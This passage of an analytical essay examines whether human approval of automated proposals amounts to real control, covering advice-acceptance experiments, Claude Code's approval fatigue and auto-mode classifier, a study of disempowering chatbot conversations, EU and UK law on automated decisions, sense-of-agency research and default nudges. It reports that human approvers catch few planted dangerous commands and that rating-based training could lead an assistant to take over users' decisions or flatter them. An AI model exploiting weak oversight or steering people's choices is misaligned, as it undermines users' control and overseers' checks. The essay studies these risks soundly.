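These experiments show that a proposal can affect whether a person decides at all, as well as what she decides. The participants could say "I don't know" as easily as before, but most of those who would have done so accepted the chatbot's answer. The experiments can't show that chatbots make people less accurate in general, because the advice was deliberately wrong. Someone who has had good answers from a chatbot for months has some reason to trust the next one.

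People also reject correct advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. Participants rejected it in 30.5 per cent of all trials, and about two thirds of those rejections were of correct advice. This means they rejected 28 per cent of the correct advice and accepted 61 per cent of the incorrect advice. If rejecting incorrect advice always gave them the right answer, they were right in about 64 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent if they had approved everything.

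A richer display of the advice didn't help participants tell good advice from bad, but made them more likely to accept both. Between the plainest interface and the richest, acceptance of correct advice rose from 68 to 77 per cent, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 44 to 35 per cent. A designer who added explanations to the traveller's approval screen might see the same rise in acceptance and mistake it for better understanding.

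Many people also dislike handing over decisions. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants were asked how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human one. Participants delegated less than would have paid off for them, even after learning that the agents outperformed them. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, so distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people value making decisions themselves.

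This counts against the view that people are eager to be relieved of their decisions. But it may be compatible with the film experiments, because people who delegate give up in advance the right to decide, while people who take advice or approve a proposal keep it. So people who dislike delegating may be happy with an "Approve" button, even if they then do little of the judging. This is only a guess, because neither group of researchers compared the two arrangements directly.

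### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

The best figures on how people approve a system's actions come from programming. Claude Code, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and originally it asked permission first by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

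According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. A rate this high could mean that the proposals are good or that nobody is reading them. Imagine two programmers who each receive 1,000 requests and approve 97 per cent of them. The first reads them all and rejects the 30 she doesn't want. The second reads only 100, rejects 30 of those and approves the other 900 unread. If the unread requests are similar to the ones she read, she has approved about 270 that she would have rejected had she read them.

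The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

A better test is to plant a bad proposal and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. That decline looks much more like fatigue than poor judgement alone.

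The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so programmers on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Still, 13.6 per cent is very far from anything that would count as effective control.

A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the software approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people granted it more autonomy as they gained experience. Like the approval rate, this could reflect well-founded trust or weariness.

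In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team customers so that a second piece of software reviews each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In October Anthropic announced that it would make this "auto mode" the default in most of its Claude apps as well.

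Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands planted in the study. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, so people who approve each command by hand may be working on riskier projects. An AI model also graded the harm.

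A programmer in auto mode no longer confirms each command, but if she had been pressing "Approve" without reading, she has lost very little control. She still sets the task, and software that checks commands against her instructions may carry out her wishes more faithfully than she did by approving commands when tired. But Anthropic writes most of the rules for what counts as dangerous, and many users will have auto mode because it was the default. Users who had already set their own default kept it, although some saw a prompt to switch.

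Programming may be unusually well suited to this arrangement. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at Spotify, argues that delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, a machine can check the outcome, and little is at stake. The researchers consider a non-stop return flight under $500 highly suitable for delegation and a honeymoon hardly suitable at all. The traveller's request for somewhere quiet in Porto under €120 is in between, because the assistant can check the price but has to infer the noise level from reviews.

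These criteria leave out whether the agent is loyal, which can change after people have come to rely on it. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes how the company behind Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, began in 2011 to let through ads that met its standards for unobtrusiveness. The company charged larger advertisers for inclusion and made the new arrangement the default. Users who had installed the tool to block all ads had approved nothing new, but for them Aghion and Tirole's *α*, the probability that the agent's preferred choice is also the user's, may have fallen.

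### Messages people wished they hadn't sent

Approval matters more when the action is supposed to express the person herself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions conflict with her values.

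A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. For instance, a conversation has "action distortion potential" if the user largely hands over actions that involve her values, such as what to write to a partner. They looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to express regret.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
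|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions had actually been distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgements had actually been distorted | None found |

Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgements or actions were rarer than those with severe potential to distort beliefs, but each of these two kinds still made up more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

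The cases of distorted action are closest to the traveller's approval. Users asked Claude what to say to partners, relatives and former partners, sent what it wrote, and regretted it. They had approved every word, since they could see the message before sending it. Yet some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Saying "it wasn't me" is better evidence than regret that a message wasn't the user's own, because the user is disowning the message as well as its result. Regret alone doesn't show this, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is bad.

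Sharma and colleagues think the measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell Claude. Most users whose beliefs had been distorted showed no regret and kept those beliefs. The rates could also be too high. Another Claude model did the rating, and although more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, a small share of false alarms can make up much of a rate below one in a thousand.

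By Sharma and colleagues' definition, deference and the loss of a skill aren't disempowering in themselves. A traveller who can no longer read a paper map therefore isn't disempowered, but she would be if an assistant led her to book a week with her family after she had already decided she didn't want one.

In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Users may have been grateful for help they wanted, or flattered by an assistant that agreed with them. Companies often use such ratings to train their assistants, so an assistant could learn to take over more of people's decisions because they like it at the time. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this is happening. They found that conversations with this potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but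 couldn't tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

### When the law looks behind the approval

Courts and legislators have had to settle when a human's approval counts as a decision, mostly to protect the person it affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank might try to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends.

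In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether producing a credit score can itself count as a decision (case C-634/21). The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a score, a lender had refused her a loan, and SCHUFA would explain only in general terms how it calculated scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise applicants would often have no way to get the score explained, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender usually could not explain the score.

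In effect, the Court gave legal weight to real authority. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score keeps the right to lend to them but rarely uses it. The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. If the scores are accurate, the same pattern of refusals might occur even if every loan officer checked the file carefully.

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Approval by a loan officer who has five seconds for each file and no power to depart from the score would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. But the Act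 also makes automated decisions easier to use. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without a human if they inform the people affected and let them contest the outcome and ask for human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to make human oversight effective. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including most of those that score people's creditworthiness, so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the start of these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

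These rules do little for the traveller. The two data protection laws mainly concern decisions that organisations make about people, whereas she is approving a purchase for herself, and an assistant that books hotels is not a high-risk system. Even for loan officers, Article 14 may require too little. People in the film experiments kept accepting wrong answers when mistakes cost them money, and a warning about automation bias may be no more effective than that penalty. A bank could learn more by adding a few files with deliberately wrong scores to each officer's queue and counting how many the officer catches, but Article 14 sets no minimum for that number.

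## Whether feeling in control shows who is in control

A loan officer who confirms credit scores without opening the files may still believe that she decided every case. According to premise 4, a click or an approval feels the same to people whether the outcome depends on their own aims and reasons or on someone else's. Psychologists call part of this experience the "sense of agency", the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Most of their experiments use key presses and beeps, but they help explain when people feel in control and how often that feeling is accurate.

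### Two ways of knowing that one did something

Suppose a man presses a switch, the hall light comes on, and he immediately senses that he turned it on. His wife then tells him that the light is on a timer and the switch doesn't work, so he concludes that he didn't turn it on. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, would call his immediate sense a feeling of agency, which automatically registers whether one is the agent. His conclusion is a judgement of agency, a belief about who the agent was. People base such judgements largely on the feeling, but also on what they know about the situation.

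Psychologists disagree about where the feeling of being in control comes from. One theory is that the brain predicts what a movement will look and feel like and compares the prediction with what happens. Daniel Wegner argued instead that people infer that they caused an action, mostly afterwards. They feel most strongly that they did something if they thought of it beforehand, the thought matched what happened and nothing else seemed to cause it. Synofzik and his co-authors combine the two theories. They think the brain weighs cues by how reliable they are at the time, so people rely more on what they see and expect when the signals from their own movement are weak.

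When the traveller clicks on the Miramar, nearly all these cues suggest that she is the agent. She moved her finger, the page changed as she expected, and she had just been thinking about the hotel. The cues would be the same if the Miramar were second on the list because it paid more commission. This gives premise 4 some theoretical support, at least for the feeling of agency. Her judgement could change if she learned about the commission.

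### Measuring a feeling in milliseconds

Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how far they caused or controlled something. Ratings can't measure the feeling of agency, because giving one requires a judgement. For the feeling, researchers usually rely on intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and his colleagues described in 2002. When people act voluntarily, they tend to perceive the act and its effect as closer together in time than they were. When the movement is involuntary, for instance because a researcher pulls the person's finger, the two tend to seem further apart.

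Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, used a method called interval estimation. One trial goes like this:

1. The participant presses a footswitch, and a red area appears on the screen. She moves the cursor into it.
2. Two green targets appear, one on each side. She chooses one and clicks on it whenever she is ready.
3. The computer beeps 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later. She has been told that the delay could be anything from 50 to 950 milliseconds.
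4. She estimates the time between hitting the target and hearing the beep.

If the delay was 400 milliseconds and a participant says 350, her error is −50. People are bad at judging such short times, so each participant completed 36 trials in each condition, and the researchers compared the average errors. They took a lower average to mean more binding and so a stronger feeling of agency.

Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency. Synofzik and colleagues warned that it may reflect any perceived link between cause and effect, whether or not the person caused anything. Woolford and Suzuki (2026, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*) cite an experiment in which people passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key. The key press and the tone that followed seemed closer together in time, just as if they had pressed the key themselves.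 Other work the paper cites suggests that binding depends on how likely one event is to have caused the other, not on whether anyone intended it.

Woolford and Suzuki also ran their own experiment, in which people moved a cursor to a virtual button alone, with another person or with a computer. Binding did not differ detectably between these conditions. When two people shared the cursor, those who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed more binding, but this relationship did not appear when the partner was a computer. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict a movement and its effects.

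Even if binding does measure agency, it measures agency over the result of a click, while our question is about agency over the choice behind it. The traveller's click causes the booking whether she compared twelve hotels or took the first one she saw. She could feel strongly and correctly that she made the booking without having done much to choose the hotel.

### Feeling too much agency, or too little

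In 1999 Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested whether people could feel they had intended another person's action. Each of 51 students worked with a partner who was secretly helping the researchers. The two rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and the student rated how much she had intended each stop.

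On four trials, the partner followed secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name through headphones half a minute before the stop, a few seconds before it, or just after it. Students rated these forced stops as more intended when they heard the name a few seconds before than at either of the other times. The experiment is known as "I Spy", after the book the picture came from.

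The students were helping to move the board, so they may have felt, correctly, that they had contributed to a joint movement. Their ratings therefore need not show that they thought they had made the stop by themselves. But this doesn't explain why the timing of the word affected their ratings, since the partner forced the stop in every case.

People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own actions to someone else. In another experiment from the same year, students heard easy questions and answered on a partner's behalf by pressing one of two keys marked "yes" and "no". The partner's fingers lay on top of theirs, and the students tried to sense the partner's unconscious muscle movements. The partner had heard no questions and made no relevant movements. The students answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly, so they were clearly using their own knowledge, but they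 attributed 37 per cent of the influence on the answers to their partner.

These experiments concern who performed an action. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues studied something closer to a choice between hotels. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they secretly handed the participant the photograph she had rejected and asked why she had chosen it. Participants often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which the researchers call choice blindness. In *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), they describe the method as a way to "get between" people's decisions and the outcomes they receive.

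Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. The reasons people gave for the swapped faces were also about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Researchers have since used the method for more serious choices. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies it to investments and pensions, and reports that in earlier studies many people missed the swap even when researchers allowed for attention and engagement with the task.

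Choice blindness shows that people can fluently and sincerely explain an outcome they didn't choose, but it doesn't show that recommender systems replace people's choices. A booking site doesn't normally swap hotels after a traveller has chosen one, and she would probably notice if it did. Some participants may also have found the two faces about equally attractive, and so had little reason to remember which they had picked.

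### When choosing is easy

People also seem to feel more in control when an action is easy to select. In a typical experiment, an arrow flashes on a screen too briefly for the participant to notice. A second, visible arrow tells her whether to press the left or right key, and a coloured patch appears after she presses it. If both arrows point the same way, she can select the key more easily and tends to report more control over the patch, even though the first arrow gives her no extra control over it. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) suggest that such effects occur because people's sense of agency draws on signals from preparing and selecting an action, before they know its result.

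Recommender systems also make selection easier. If the effect carries over, travellers should feel more in control when a list has an obviously attractive hotel near the top than when it is jumbled, whatever the reason for its order. This is only an inference, and the two kinds of ease may have little in common, since selecting a key takes a fraction of a second and choosing a hotel can involve several minutes of comparing prices and reviews.

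Even if the inference is right, the traveller's feeling would not always mislead her. Choosing might be easy because the site has put quiet hotels first and she wants a quiet hotel, or because it has placed a hotel that pays high commission above two obviously worse ones. The ease would be similar in both cases, so she couldn't tell from it whose aims the list serves.

The number of options also affects people's sense of agency. In an experiment that Pagliari and colleagues describe, it was strongest when people could choose among the most actions and weakest when only one was available. A list of several hundred hotels might therefore make the traveller feel free even though she looks at only five or six, while a single proposal from her assistant should make her feel less free. This is also an inference, but it suggests that people would more easily notice a loss of control when approving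 a proposal than when choosing from a ranked list.

A computer can sometimes increase people's sense of agency by ignoring some of their commands. In a game that Pagliari and colleagues describe, players tried to move a dot that responded after a delay, which made the task very difficult. They had a stronger sense of agency when the computer ignored their incorrect commands than when it carried out every command. This feeling was only partly an illusion. The players had less control over each movement of the dot but were better able to get it where they wanted, much as a driver with satellite navigation is better able to reach her destination.

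People can also feel less in control when their actual control hasn't changed. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) reports that people's sense of their own agency tends to fall when they see an AI system as more of an agent. An assistant with a name and a friendly voice might therefore leave the traveller feeling less in charge than a plain form running the same software. Designers could use such effects deliberately. Pagliari and colleagues say that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems, and that creating them raises ethical questions, although they may help keep an operator alert.

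### When the computer does part of the work

In the experiment with the green targets, Coyle and colleagues also varied how much the computer helped. Software pulled the cursor towards the nearest target, and at the highest level it kept doing so even if the participant stopped moving the mouse. The researchers analysed the results of 24 people.

| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
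|---|---|
| None | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16.3 milliseconds |
| Medium | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | +4.5 milliseconds |

Of the differences between neighbouring levels of help, only the one between mild and medium was statistically significant. Coyle and colleagues suggest that there may be a tipping point up to which a computer can help without weakening people's sense of agency. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference was about 26 milliseconds, individual averages varied by much more than that, and the overall comparison was borderline significant. Participants' comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help, so noticing help doesn't seem to be enough to weaken their sense of agency.

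The software helped participants reach the target they had chosen, so the choice was just as much theirs at the higher levels of help. If the measure is right, they felt less agency because they did less of the moving. People can therefore feel less in control even when the choice is still just as much their own.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) automated parts of the decision itself. They asked 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them experts at controlling aircraft, to keep a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. The software always detected the danger, but the researchers varied how much of the remaining work it did.

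| Level of automation | Who chose the new heading | Who entered it | Who pressed the key to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The third level closely resembles the traveller's "Approve" button. Participants completed nine trials at each level, estimating the time between the key press and a message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked. At full automation, they estimated the time from a light and sound marking the computer's action to the same message. After each set of trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

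With each increase in automation, participants gave longer estimates and lower ratings, which suggests that both the feeling and the judgement of agency weakened. This counts against premise 4 as a general claim, because people who only pressed the final key had a different experience from people who had also chosen the heading. Participants pressed a key in both cases, but they seem to have registered when the computer had done more of the deciding.

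However, these participants could see what the computer was doing, and they tried all four levels in one session. A traveller looking at a ranked list sees only the finished order and has no other version to compare it with. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for hidden steering than for help that people can see.

The experiment was also small, and automation made no clear difference to the time estimates at the shortest of the three delays, 0.75 seconds. The average correlation between estimates and ratings was −0.84. But each person's correlation was based on only four points, and both measures changed steadily with automation, so a strong correlation is not surprising. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019), a review, adds that automation may have weakened people's perception of the link between the action and its effect. If so, the time estimates are not separate evidence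 that people felt less like agents.

### Telling a computer what to do

At the third level of automation, people approved a heading the computer had chosen. People can also instruct a computer and leave it to act, as the traveller does when she asks for somewhere quiet in Porto under €120. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on how people experience the results.

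In the first experiment, which had 35 participants after exclusions, a key press caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After each trial, they estimated one of three intervals: key press to beep, beep to voice, or voice to movement.

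Participants perceived the time between the key press and the beep as shorter than it was, which is the usual sign of agency. They estimated the time between the beep and the voice with no clear error, and perceived the time between the voice and the movement as longer than it was. Choosing the direction made no detectable difference. Didion and colleagues conclude that participants felt agency over the beep but not over the movement of the square.

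Participants had little reason to care where the square went, so the second experiment used a game in which they moved a ghost left or right to win or lose 10 points. The researchers also removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. After every 18 trials, participants rated how much they had caused the ghost to move, on a scale from 0 to 4. The analysis included 47 people.

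| What the researchers measured | Participant chose the direction | Computer chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Time from key press to voice | Seemed shorter | Seemed shorter |
| Time from voice to movement | No binding | No binding |
| Judgement of having caused the movement | Mostly strong | Mostly weak |

On average, participants underestimated the time from key press to voice by about 42 milliseconds and overestimated the time from voice to movement by about 31 milliseconds. The overestimate was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), so it doesn't prove that participants felt no agency over the ghost, but it gives no sign that they felt any. Again, whether they had chosen the direction made no detectable difference to these estimates, although it made a large difference to their judgements.

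The judgements were sensible. The ghost moved whenever these participants pressed the space bar, so in one sense they caused every movement. But they mostly said they hadn't, apparently because they hadn't determined where it went. This is close to judging by counterfactual control, since a participant who chose the direction could have sent the ghost the other way. Success alone can't explain the strong judgements, because people who won points when the computer chose the direction gave themselves little credit.

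The evidence about feelings has two problems. Participants never estimated the whole time from their key press to the ghost's movement. The second interval began with the computer's voice, so it tests their feeling of agency over the movement only indirectly. Didion and colleagues also adjusted the estimation errors for the length of each interval, which normally makes errors average about zero over the whole experiment. If one interval then seems too short, another will tend to seem too long. The difference between the two intervals is therefore more reliable than the claim that people felt agency over one event and none over the other.

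Participants could judge well partly because they had seen that an arrow key set the direction and the space bar did not. The traveller knows that her assistant followed her instruction to look for somewhere quiet, but she may not know why it picked this hotel from fourteen suitable ones. If she judges that she chose the hotel, she may be taking credit for a part of the decision she didn't make.

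What people are told can also affect whether they judge themselves to be the agent. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people acted together with a computer. The binding results showed no sign of a shared feeling of agency, but participants judged themselves to be the agent when the researchers told them they had caused the outcome. A confirmation page that congratulates the traveller on her choice might have a similar effect.

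Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people stop and think about their responsibility, because an instinctive feeling of agency can't be relied on to do this. A pause would help the traveller more if the assistant also showed her what it had decided for her, since otherwise she would only be thinking longer about the same incomplete information.

### From key presses to bookings

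Didion and colleagues say they can't show their results would apply to personal assistants or other systems with more serious consequences. Their participants chose from two or four directions and saw the result within a couple of seconds, whereas the traveller chooses among many hotels and may not discover for a month that her room is noisy. The experiments also include nothing like the gradual change in opinions that researchers found on X.

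According to Didion and colleagues, a definition of "sense of agency" proposed by Patricia Cornelio and others excludes recommender systems and many autonomous systems, because it requires an intentional action by an individual and a physical target for that action. Under this definition, the traveller can have a sense of agency over clicking on the Miramar, but the term does not apply to the Miramar's place in the list.

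The word "agency" can also mean something much broader. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on how people interact with computers and found that authors often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably and with many meanings, including the immediate experience of causing an outcome and a person's material influence on a situation. A finding about that experience need not apply to that influence. The traveller could feel fully in control of her click whether or not she thinks the hotel was her own choice, so researchers would have to ask her about the hotel to find out.

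## What people report after being steered

Researchers have asked people this sort of question just after a default influenced them. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) paid 454 people to take a short online survey, then asked whether they would do a longer version that took another five minutes for no extra money. One group saw two options with neither selected. A second group saw "Longer Version" already selected, and a third saw a note saying most people had chosen the longer version.

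Of those who saw a preselected answer, 61 per cent agreed to the longer version, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw empty options. The note about other people made no clear difference. Everyone then rated four statements about the choice, such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself", on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.83, and the groups did not differ detectably in autonomy or satisfaction with the choice.

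The researchers repeated the test in a larger experiment with 1,322 people, about half of whom made the choice for real. This time the default had no significant effect. When no option was preselected, 43.4 per cent agreed to the longer version, compared with 49.5 per cent when it was the default and 49.3 per cent when the default came with an explanation. Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before answering, which may have weakened the default, since White and colleagues found that defaults matter less when people have more time. Experienced autonomy again did not differ detectably between the groups, even for people who read how the default was meant to influence them.

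Among people who correctly remembered how the question had looked, the unexplained default did seem to increase agreement, with 61.6 per cent agreeing compared with 45 per cent without it. The autonomy results were the same. But this comparison is less reliable, because remembering a preselected answer is a different task from remembering that no answer was preselected, so the people who passed the memory test may differ between the two groups.

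### What the averages could have missed

Wachner and colleagues predicted that real defaults would not reduce experienced autonomy, and they counted the lack of a significant difference as support. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the groups were equal. To show that, researchers normally decide in advance on the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

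We can estimate what the first of these experiments could have missed. Each group had about 150 members, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is therefore about

1.96 × 0.65 × √(2/150) ≈ 0.15 points.

So even if the averages had been identical, the data would have been compatible with an average loss of 0.15 points on the five-point scale. That average includes everyone who would have given the same answer anyway. If nobody rejected an option because it was the default, the default changed the answers of about 16 per cent of people. If only those people felt less free, an average loss of 0.15 points would mean they lost about 0.9 points each (0.15 divided by 0.16). The experiment is good evidence that the default didn't make people in general feel much less free, but it could have missed a large loss among the few people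 the default steered.

The stakes were also low, as Wachner and colleagues acknowledge, and they call for experiments on choices that matter more. Someone who gives up five minutes to help with research may not care much whether she would have done it unprompted, and may be pleased to have helped. The traveller who later finds €14 of insurance on her bill has more reason to mind.

In both the real and the imagined choices, however, people who felt more pressure to pick the longer version tended to report less autonomy, though the correlation was fairly weak (about −0.25). The autonomy scale can therefore pick up influence that people notice, but we can't tell from this whether it also picks up influence they don't notice.

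### Imagining a default

The other half of the 1,322 participants only imagined being asked to take the longer survey. Those who imagined a default and read an explanation of it expected less autonomy (3.69 on average) than those who imagined empty options (3.90), a fairly small difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Those who imagined the default without an explanation averaged 3.78 and did not differ significantly from either group.

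Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, had already found stronger effects in imagined choices that involved money. In one scenario, a new tenant receives a list of 14 "green" amenities, each adding $2 to $10 to the monthly rent. People expected to feel less autonomous when every amenity was preselected (an average of 3.36) than when none was (3.89).

Another group saw a list with nothing preselected and a line urging them to think of the environment and choose as many amenities as possible. They felt more pressure than people who didn't see the line, but expected just as much autonomy. People seem to mind open persuasion less than a default, perhaps because they can see the attempt and argue with it.

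The explanations in these experiments usually mentioned that people rarely notice nudges. In the last of the three, which had 750 participants, Wachner and colleagues left that statement out for some people. Expected autonomy under a default was 3.22 with the statement and 3.48 without it, compared with 3.65 when there was no default. Only the 3.22 was significantly below 3.65, so the researchers concluded that people's worries came mainly from the statement. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the difference between 3.22 and 3.48 was not significant either.

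The people who imagined a default couldn't choose anything, so they were rating a decision they never made. They may also have been giving an opinion of the practice, since someone can object to a company ticking boxes for its customers and still feel fine about having left one ticked. We therefore can't conclude that people fear nudges in theory but don't mind them when they encounter them.

Participants in *Experiencing Nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2017) made choices themselves, but for an imaginary apartment, which they furnished with green or ordinary amenities. Some began with every amenity set to green, some with none set to green, and some had to choose each one with no default.

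The same researchers later ran three experiments with 2,083 people, reported in *Experiencing default nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2024). A default in favour of the socially beneficial option led more people to choose it. The researchers also asked participants about autonomy, satisfaction, threats to freedom of choice and objections to the arrangement. Michaelsen's thesis, *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges*, which includes this work, concludes that the findings give a "generally positive picture" of how people experience defaults. But these defaults served a good cause, and people may be more forgiving of them than of a pre-ticked box that earns a website commission.

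People also tend to go along with defaults and other nudges after learning about them. Bruns and Paunov (2021), in *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, reviewed tests of whether openness about a nudge changes how well it works. Openness made the nudge more effective in 33 cases, made no difference in 52 and made it less effective in two. This count doesn't account for study size, but Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, also concludes that giving people a good opportunity to see through a nudge generally doesn't weaken it.

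This is some evidence that people don't mind being nudged in these ways. If they resented the influence, more of them would probably resist it once they knew about it. The evidence is weaker when people skim the notice or don't care enough about the choice to change it. A notice saying "we selected this option for you" may also work as a recommendation.

### Feeling out of control on YouTube and TikTok

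People often report a loss of control when they talk about recommender systems. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 Americans who had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the past week. Each named the three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time, and the three that made them feel least in control. The table shows the six features they mentioned most often.

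| Feature | Mentions | Share of mentions that described less control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |

The features that people associated with control mostly let them decide in advance what to watch. Irrelevant recommendations always reduced people's sense of control, because they had to scroll past them, but relevant ones divided opinion almost evenly. Some people liked suggestions that matched their tastes, while others felt less in control because good suggestions kept them watching for longer than they had intended.

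The survey can't show how much control people felt overall, because everyone had to name three things of each kind. It describes the app as it was several years ago, so it is mainly of historical interest. In 28 answers, people credited their own willpower for feeling in control, but in only one did someone blame a lack of willpower for feeling out of control. Lukoff and colleagues suspect a self-serving bias. If they are right, people will tend to say they made the decisions they are happy with and blame the app for the rest, whoever was responsible.

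They then worked with 13 users on possible redesigns. The users wanted more control when they had something specific in mind, such as cooking a recipe, and less when they only wanted to relax. Someone who opens an app to be entertained has delegated the choice of videos, much as the traveller delegates the choice of hotel, but they may regret it if they meant to delegate for only twenty minutes and are still watching at midnight.

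In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) had 20 people aged 21 to 28 use four versions of the TikTok feed on their own accounts, each for 4 to 12 minutes. After each version, participants rated their sense of agency and estimated how long they had been watching.

| Version of TikTok | Average agency rating | Average overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Usual feed | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
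| Feed stops after a fixed number of videos | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Each video waits for a tap | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

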